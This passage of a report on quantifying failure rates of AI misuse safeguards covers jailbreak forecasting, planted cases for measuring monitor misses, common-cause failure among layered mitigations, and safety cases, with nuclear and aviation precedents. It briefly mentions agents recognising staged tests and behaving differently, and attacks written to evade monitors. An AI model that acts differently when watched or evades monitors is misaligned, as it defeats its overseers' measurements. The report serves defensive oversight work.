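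Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for key terms. The average error for the riskiest query was only a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

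The method has limits that matter for regulation. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion user queries would require a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has checked. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt. Each forecast depends on only ten queries, so another test set could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which a regulator would surely want.

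Even so, the forecasts use information that the rule of three does not use. After 1,000 clean trials, the rule gives the same bound whether all the attacks failed completely or several nearly worked. A developer could perhaps apply the same idea to a classifier by measuring how close each test attack came to the blocking threshold.

### Estimating a monitor's misses from planted cases

A monitor's misses are hard to find by searching real traffic. The hypothetical classifier described earlier misses about 20 of ten million requests a month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million requests that the classifier had let through.

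Developers can avoid this search by planting known harmful cases and counting how many the monitor catches. Suppose a developer plants 300 cases in a month and the monitor catches 282. The estimated miss rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 9%. If the monitor also flagged 47 real incidents that month, the developer could estimate that there were 47/0.94, or 50, and that the monitor missed three.

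That conclusion holds only if the monitor finds real cases as easily as planted ones. If it misses half of the real cases, there were 94 incidents and 47 went unnoticed, yet the developer would see the same flags.

Real cases may well be harder to detect than planted ones. Engineers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. They also have reason to choose clear examples, because they must be certain that each case is harmful, while people who misuse a model try to look innocent. If engineers also trained the monitor on the collection the cases come from, it may recognise them for that reason alone. When a monitor watches an agent, the agent may recognise a staged situation and behave differently.

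The developer also decides how many obvious and disguised cases to plant, which affects the overall miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of obvious cases and 40% of disguised ones. With nine obvious cases for every disguised one, the overall miss rate is 5.8%, but with equal numbers it is 21%. Reporting a separate rate for each type would let an official calculate the overall rate for a different mixture. Developers could make the disguised cases more realistic by adapting past incidents, or by having a separate team write them to evade the monitor.

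FAR.AI's check of its automated judge shows how much an estimated miss rate can depend on the labels. Staff read 600 responses and decided which were true jailbreaks. By their first labels, the judge had missed 74 of 260 jailbreaks, or 28.5%. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 responses on which judge and staff had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Relabelling alone lowered the estimate by about five percentage points, to the 23.6% (58 of 246) that FAR.AI reports. The procedure slightly favours the judge, because nobody rechecked the responses on which staff and judge agreed, where both could have been wrong.

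The sample included 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, and the second review found no true jailbreaks among them. FAR.AI therefore could not measure how many jailbreaks its judge misses for these models, even though its most striking result is that their successors had none. Adding harmful answers written in the style of these models to the sample would let FAR.AI measure this.

### How low a failure rate can testing show?

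Engineers who write aircraft software faced the same statistical problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers systems that should fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Testing thousands of copies at once would still take decades.

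The table gives roughly how many independent trials a tester needs to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below a given level.

| Failure rate | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

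Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and concluded that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing. A similar objection applies to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Their method needs fewer tests only because it relies on the assumption that a straight line also holds for failures nobody has yet seen. Checking that assumption for failure rates of one in a billion would require the tests the method was meant to avoid.

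In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate, after watching it run without failure, should give it only about a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. This is compatible with the 95% chance of a success in FAR.AI's example, which assumes that the true failure rate is as bad as the upper bound. The 50% is an average over all the failure rates that the observer considers possible.

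The 1993 limits affect AI mitigations differently. Three million hours of flight is hard to arrange, but three million queries is a small share of a large developer's daily traffic. It is harder to write three million independent, realistic attacks and to judge the results. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless responses, as FAR.AI's did, would wrongly flag about 69,000 responses in three million trials even if the mitigation never failed. People would have to check all of them before the developer could claim that no attack had succeeded.

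The trials must also all be of the same system. If a developer retrains a classifier after two million trials without a failure, those trials were of the old version. Some of the evidence may carry over to the new one, but the rule of three can't be used to count it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can include such evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. However, few people can honestly specify a whole prior, and a different prior may give a very different estimate.

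In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a method that researchers now call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

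Suppose the developer wants to show that the rate is below 0.1%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.01% if the assessor's belief is right, and just above 0.1% if it is wrong. A rate just above the target is the hardest to detect, so it makes a clean test least informative. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% is at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

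An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 can be about 96% confident, after 1,000 trials without a failure, that it is no higher than one in 1,000. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 830 such trials, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. For a target of one in a million, with the same 90% starting confidence in a rate ten times lower, the number falls from three million to about 830,000. The method cuts testing by a factor of nearly four but doesn't remove the limits found in 1993.

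The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 3,300 clean trials, slightly more than under the rule of three. If the developer claimed 90% and so stopped after 830 clean trials, but the evidence supported only 50% at the start, the justified confidence would be about 68%. The method is conservative only in how it fills in what the assessor leaves unspecified, so it doesn't protect against a stated belief that is too optimistic.

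The prior belief must also rest on evidence other than the test itself, or the assessor would count the same results twice. As with the rule of three, the trials must be independent and resemble the cases the mitigation will later face, which is the assumption that attackers who learn are most likely to break. For aircraft software, an assessor might base the prior on a strict development process and a long record of similar systems. Classifiers have a much shorter record, and Anthropic's public test showed that a clean result for one version may not hold for another.

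## How are the failure rates of several mitigations combined?

If mitigations fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that they all fail on the same attempt. For example, two independent mitigations that each miss 5% of harmful requests would both miss 0.25% of them. This estimate is usually too low, because mitigations often fail for the same reason, and even a small overlap in their failures can make the joint rate several times higher. Developers seldom publish a joint rate, with or without accounting for overlap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of mitigations but nobody states how much a layer helps.

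### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one event and follows it forward, branching at each mitigation according to whether it works. Suppose that users send a model 10,000 harmful requests, and that refusal training, a classifier and monitoring each miss 5% of harmful requests. If the three fail independently, 500 requests get past refusal training, 25 of those get past the classifier, and about one of those also gets past monitoring.

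Each branch needs a conditional probability, so the classifier's 5% must be its miss rate on requests that have already got past refusal training. Testing the classifier on a sample of all harmful requests could understate this rate, because requests that get past one mitigation may also be unusually hard for the next one to catch.

In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, from the outcome to prevent, such as a malicious user getting usable help, back to its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Misuse through the developer's own service requires all three mitigations to fail, so an AND gate joins the three failures. Theft of the model's weights bypasses all three mitigations, so it enters the tree separately, through an OR gate.

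For independent causes, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities, and an OR gate with two causes gives 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). If the yearly chance of serious misuse is 1% through the service and 2% through stolen weights, the total is about 3%. If the service's mitigations failed a tenth as often, the total would still be about 2.1%. An event tree that began with a request to the service would omit the risk from stolen weights, which is the larger of the two.

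### The effect of a shared cause

Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is the beta factor, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the remaining independent failures. For two mitigations, the joint failure probability is then

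*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

where *c* is the probability that the shared cause defeats both, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that each fails when the shared cause is absent.

Suppose 10% of each mitigation's failures share a cause. Then *c* is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, and each mitigation also fails independently in about 4.5% of cases. Both mitigations fail together in about 0.7% of cases, nearly three times the rate if all their failures were independent.

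| Mitigations, each missing 5% | Independent | 5% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.70% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 0.26% | 0.51% |
| Four | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 0.50% |

With 10% of failures shared, a third mitigation lowers the joint failure rate only from 0.7% to about 0.5%. An official who assumed independence would expect 0.0125%, which is too low by a factor of 40. Adding more mitigations with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. Two mitigations that share 5% of their failures have a slightly lower joint rate than three that share 10%. A developer may therefore gain more from making its existing mitigations less alike than from adding another.

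In the event tree, 500 of the 10,000 requests would still get past refusal training, but about 70 would get past the classifier and 51 past the monitoring. The monitoring would still catch 95% of harmful requests if all of them reached it, but it catches only about a quarter of those that get past the first two mitigations.

The beta factor was designed for machines that fail by chance, but attackers deliberately look for weaknesses that several mitigations share. A beta factor measured on ordinary harmful requests could therefore be much too low for a determined attacker.

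### What makes AI mitigations fail together?

Shared training data is one likely cause of mitigations failing together. If a developer uses the same harmful examples for refusal training and for the classifier, and those examples omit a hazardous substance, both mitigations may miss questions about it. A shared base model can have a similar effect, because a classifier built from a copy of the model it protects may misread the same requests. A single misconfiguration can also disconnect several filters from a product at once, even if the developer trained them differently.

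Long before current AI models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failures. It also reports that, for many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Using another company's model as a monitor may therefore help less over time.

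*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) also provides some direct evidence about defences. It describes an earlier test of seven defence layers in which failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. If two mitigations each miss 5%, correlations in that range would give a joint failure rate between 1.7% and 3.8%. However, the test covered only one model and one adversary, and almost all the correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for attack difficulty. Perhaps the layers shared no particular flaw and some attacks were hard for all of them to stop. In that case, the joint failure rate would be just as high, but replacing one layer with a differently trained one might not lower it much.

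*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protection channels that rely on different physical measurements, technologies or power sources. A developer could similarly combine a monitor that reads a model's answers with one that watches an agent's actions, and have separate teams configure them. Imperfect layers are still worth having. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favors using several safety techniques because no single one guarantees enough safety. In the example above, the second mitigation still cuts the miss rate from 5% to 0.7%.

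Developers can measure much of this overlap by running each mitigation on the attacks that got past the previous one. In the example, the classifier would miss about 70 of the 500 requests it received, or 14%. The 14% belongs in the event tree instead of the 5%. The samples shrink quickly, though, and testers would have to start with 10,000 attacks to have about 70 left for testing the monitoring.

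### From joint failure to residual risk

Residual risk also depends on the number of attempts, how much the model contributes to harm, and how severe the harm is. Suppose 50 groups a year try to carry out an attack with a model's help, and each successful attack causes $1 billion of damage. If 2% of the groups would succeed without AI and 10% would succeed with unrestricted access to the model, the model adds eight percentage points to the success rate.

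If each group's whole effort counts as one attempt and the mitigations fail together 0.7% of the time, the model adds expected damage of

50 × 0.007 × 0.08 × $1 billion = $28 million a year

That would mean one extra successful attack about every 36 years. Assuming the mitigations fail independently would give an estimate of $10 million a year. For three mitigations, the estimate would be about $20 million with the shared cause and $0.5 million without it.

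Each of the 50 groups would still have a 2% chance of succeeding without AI, for an average of one attack and $1 billion of damage a year. A developer isn't responsible for that baseline, but needs to estimate it to work out how much its model adds.

### How experts estimate the other numbers

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a way to estimate quantities that tests can't measure, such as the number of future attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

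1. Choose scenarios that represent the main combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values without AI, mainly from past incidents and other statistics.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as scores on standard tests.
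5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

For each value, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. The simulation repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges, which produces a range for the total risk instead of a single number. To test expert review, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three.

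The method can include common causes, such as an attacker's skill, which can influence several steps of the simulated attack. Murray and colleagues left out many other links for simplicity, including the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. They also warn that every scenario would look too safe if tests failed to bring out a model's full ability, and they expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in the calculation.

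*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study, shows how far experts can disagree about a single step. Experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to successfully create and deploy malware against a large company, assuming a 25% chance without AI. They were shown five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and gave an estimate for the case where each task was the hardest that the group's AI model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

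Seven experts, in two discussion groups, answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. For the hardest task, the other five gave final estimates of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Both 38% estimates came from one group, which thought real malware development was much messier than solving isolated exercises. The other group thought many criminals lacked technical skill and would benefit greatly from such a model.

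The experts heard their own group's arguments before giving their final answers, so their five estimates aren't independent. Averaging them would also give about 58%, a view none of the experts held. The disagreement is more useful because it suggests that researchers could study how well success in hacking exercises predicts success in real attacks.

These estimates assumed that the criminals already had access to the model's capabilities, by jailbreaking it or obtaining its weights. The study did not estimate how likely that access was, and the joint failure rate of the mitigations would supply part of that estimate. Relative to the 25% baseline, 38% means the model adds 13 percentage points of risk and 75% means it adds 50. Choosing one expert over another would therefore change the residual risk by a factor of nearly four, even if the failure rate were measured perfectly.

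Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the full method to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the values for one type, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and nine agreed. Each expert made about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. Disagreeing with the rest of a group is a reason to be less certain. Some experts did give wider ranges when their estimates were far from the average, but others hardly widened theirs.

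To cover the remaining scenarios, the researchers had a language model play the part of five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

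In seven of the nine scenarios, the models showed a higher risk with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. But the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right for now. A regulator could still use the models to see which assumptions matter most, or which step of an attack a mitigation most needs to block.

A simpler way to consult experts is to ask which mitigations they think work. Risto Uuk and colleagues did this in a 2024 survey of 76 experts on 27 mitigations. An expert who calls a mitigation effective may mean that it rarely fails, that it addresses an important risk, or that it would help if developers carried it out well. Independent audits, which the experts rated highly, don't have a failure rate per harmful request. Agreement among experts also doesn't help estimate how often mitigations fail from a common cause. If 90% of experts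 think a classifier is effective and 90% think the same of monitoring, we still don't know how often both would miss the same request.

### Ranges instead of precise probabilities

Some researchers think precise probabilities imply more certainty than the evidence supports. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft and replaces exact figures with broad bands, for example one for each power of ten. Assessors look for hazards systematically, trace how each could lead to harm, choose bands for likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then turns the results into a report card.

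In the approach Murray and colleagues summarise, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Mitigations would mainly lower the chance of misuse. If an assessor estimates these three factors at 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, the result could lie anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold range.

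A tenfold band may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it could hide the difference between good and poor mitigations. For example, joint miss rates of 0.25% and 0.7% of requests would fall into the same band. Bands therefore suit the least certain factors, such as attackers' intentions, better than failure rates a developer has already measured.

Publications differ on how much precision to seek. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate, and gives the scoring system of Britain's National Risk Register as an alternative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says quantitative models are critically needed, partly because they would let governments set measurable limits. A regulator could reconcile these views by accepting a broad range now and asking developers to narrow it as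 evidence accumulates.

### Safety cases with and without failure rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a system should be assumed unsafe unless the safety case shows otherwise. In the paper's example, the developer must show that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million.

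No practical test could demonstrate such a low probability directly. The illustration is instead an argument that the model isn't capable of causing that much harm, even if it tried. Such an argument needs no failure rates because it doesn't depend on mitigations. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a control safety case, which relies on mitigations to prevent misuse.

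*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how such a case could use numbers. It concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the average damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to continue. Subtracting the risk without the AI model gives the model's contribution.

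In this calculation, mitigations reduce risk by making misuse take longer. Suppose a novice needs 30 days to finish with an unprotected model, and getting past the mitigations adds 60. If 40% of novices would continue for 30 days but only 10% for 90, the mitigations stop three-quarters of those who would otherwise finish.

The testers attack refusal training and classifiers together, so the measured time already reflects any weakness the two share. The developer tests account bans separately. It tells the main testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time a different team needed to get around a ban to the measured time.

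The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but they wouldn't be if someone published a universal jailbreak. The paper therefore simulates the sudden loss of all mitigations. With its example values, the risk took three months to reach the limit, because a novice's project is slow. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month could keep the risk below the limit. The promise wouldn't be enough if attackers could cause serious harm within days. The paper calls its calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but says an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

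Other parts of the case rely on judgement, such as the claims that the testers are more skilled than most novices and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. When such claims are given probabilities, small doubts add up. Ten independent claims that are each 99% certain give only about 90% confidence in a conclusion that depends on all of them. A single mistaken assumption could also undermine several claims at once. If the model behaves differently when tested, for example, most of the measurements are unreliable.

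Developers can also write safety cases before training a model, as OpenAI proposed in September 2026. A case at that stage would have to rely on forecasts, results from earlier models, and tests of existing containment.

Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that they can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. For a regulator, the main advantage of a safety case over a bare failure rate is that it shows what else has to be true for the system to be safe.

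### Hazard analysis without probabilities

All these calculations leave out failures that nobody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that fault trees can be insufficient for AI because an AI system can create new ways to fail. Analysts can use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards without estimating their probability. STPA is based on the idea that safety is a matter of control, so analysts examine how people and software interact as well as whether each part works.

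Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasted for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these failures.

Suppose a review team suspends accounts when a monitor raises an alert, but doesn't work at weekends. The monitor correctly flags a dangerous conversation on Friday evening, and the team suspends the account on Monday. The user has two days to continue, even though the monitor meets its target miss rate and the reviewers follow their instructions. A test of the monitor alone would count this case as a success. STPA would probably reveal the problem when analysts asked what would happen if a suspension came too late.

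Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He suggests using it to complement or check existing practices, such as capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures. Language models could do part of the analysis, reducing the work for human experts. Ziosi and colleagues find that established methods of hazard analysis are still comparatively little used for frontier AI.

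A regulator can't use STPA to determine whether a risk is below a numerical limit, or which of two hazards is more likely. But developers could improve their failure estimates by using STPA before calculating them. For example, an analyst who discovers that the classifier and the monitor depend on the same configuration file knows not to simply multiply their failure rates, and can add the shared cause to the fault tree.

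## What happened in other industries that report failure probabilities?

The nuclear industry has estimated accident probabilities for half a century, using the same event trees and fault trees that AI researchers now borrow. The Reactor Safety Study, its first large estimate, understated the uncertainty, and the regulator later withdrew its support for the headline figure. The method stayed in use because it helped engineers see which weaknesses to fix first. Civil aviation and makers of industrial safety equipment also work to numerical targets, but they treat software separately because its failure rate is hard to establish.

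### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of a very severe reactor accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1972 it began calculating the probability, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

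About 60 people worked on the study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. They used event trees to trace thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Their inputs were failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, and estimated error rates for operators and maintenance staff. They concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They thought their accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five either way, which would put the rate between once in 4,000 years and once in 100,000 years.

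Operating experience could not confirm the team's estimate. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the rate of core melts was below about 1.5% per reactor-year, a limit 300 times the team's estimate. Even so, the executive summary stated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

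### What the reviewers found

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven scientists to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the study team had understated the uncertainty. The study team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate. It had also handled common-cause failures poorly, which may have lowered it.

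One problem was the formula for the probability that two safety systems fail together. Suppose each system fails once in 100 demands. Both fail once in 10,000 demands if they are independent, and once in 100 if they always fail together. The team's "square root" method took the geometric mean of these extremes, one in 1,000, regardless of how closely the failures were actually linked. Lewis and colleagues called its use for earthquakes incorrect, because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once.

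The team had defended its fault trees by citing 50 comparisons in which observed failure rates were within a factor of four of the predictions. The reviewers pointed out that these successes involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate is that of a single, well-known component. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them. One company told the reviewers that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version.

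In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman told Congress that the NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the study to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the industry's own research institute, was less critical. It argued that the 1975 results were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of four at most.

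### Three Mile Island and the 1995 policy

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes the accident to a cooling malfunction and human error. By then American reactors had accumulated perhaps 400 reactor-years of operation. At the rate Rasmussen's team had estimated, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, or 10% at the top of the team's range. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but a single event was not enough to establish that.

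The team had done better at identifying what was likely to go wrong. It had listed small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these findings too little weight in its research and regulation. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with reviving this kind of analysis, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. Both major investigations of the accident recommended using it more widely.

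The NRC also began learning more from minor failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 study in which analysts screened 19,400 event reports from plant operators. They found 169 precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong, and judged 52 of them significant. Peer review improved too. In 1987, the NRC published a draft risk study of five plants. It substantially changed the analysis and the report in response to outside comments, then put the second version through two more reviews.

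The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) turned this experience into a policy. Staff should use probabilities wherever methods and data are good enough, but only alongside the older rules, which require plants to cope with a specified set of accidents. Plants must also keep several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. The data behind a risk assessment should be public where appropriate, and the NRC committed to collecting much more data on equipment and human reliability. The NRC uses its numerical safety goals to guide general rules, not decisions about individual plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) notes that the policy had not changed since 1995.

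### Did the predictions match the accidents?

The nuclear industry's accident record depends on which accidents are counted. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 core melts. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the campaign group WISE International, quotes the physicist M.V. Ramana, who counts five commercial reactors with well-known severe accidents, three of them at Fukushima in Japan. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

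The table turns these counts into yearly rates per reactor. The intervals allow for chance alone and assume that the accidents were independent.

| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 730 to 1 in 2,600 |
| WISE International | 5 | About 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 9,200 |
| World Nuclear Association | 2 | 18,500 | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 76,000 |

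*General Conclusions* compares its rate with typical calculated rates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and finds that cores have melted 10 to 100 times more often than predicted. That is good evidence against applying such low rates to the world's reactors as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the 1975 study, which covered only water-cooled reactors of the kind then in use in the United States. The country has had one core melt at a large commercial reactor of this kind in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one would be about 18%, so the American record fits the estimate, though it also fits a rate of 1 in 1,000 reasonably well.

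Fukushima is harder to reconcile with the study. The three reactors that melted down in 2011 were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types that Rasmussen's team had analysed. An earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to all three meltdowns, so they were not independent, and the table's intervals assume that meltdowns are. The team had concluded that earthquakes added little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced and asked for much more work on the question.

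Manufacturers now claim far lower accident rates for new designs. Ramana cites claims of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for a French design and about one in two million years for an American one, and calls such estimates misleading. Accidents at older plants can't disprove these claims, and confirming them through accident-free operation would take too long. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in two million years would take six million reactor-years without a core melt, or 15,000 years with 400 reactors.

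### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft makers work to an even lower figure. American guidance allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour for any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

Regulators derived this target from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. To keep new aircraft at least as safe, regulators allowed one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance for the whole aircraft among them, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

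Hardware manufacturers can support a failure probability by combining the failure records of individual parts. Software fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake in its design, not from wear, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. Nobody can estimate that for an undiscovered mistake. Every copy of a program also contains the same mistakes, so running it on a second computer adds no protection against them. Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that measuring the failure rate through testing would take far too long.

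Aviation authorities regulate how developers write and check software. The standard DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A they must show, among other things, that their tests exercise each condition in every decision and that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Meeting these objectives makes serious mistakes less likely, but engineers can't convert a level into a failure rate.

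Both the target and the software level depend on how severe engineers think a failure would be. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing rated an erroneous activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. With that rating, even a stricter target for catastrophic failures would not have applied. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

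### Failure bands in industry

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, each with two bands of acceptable failure rates: one for systems that have to act at most once a year, and one for systems that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
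|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

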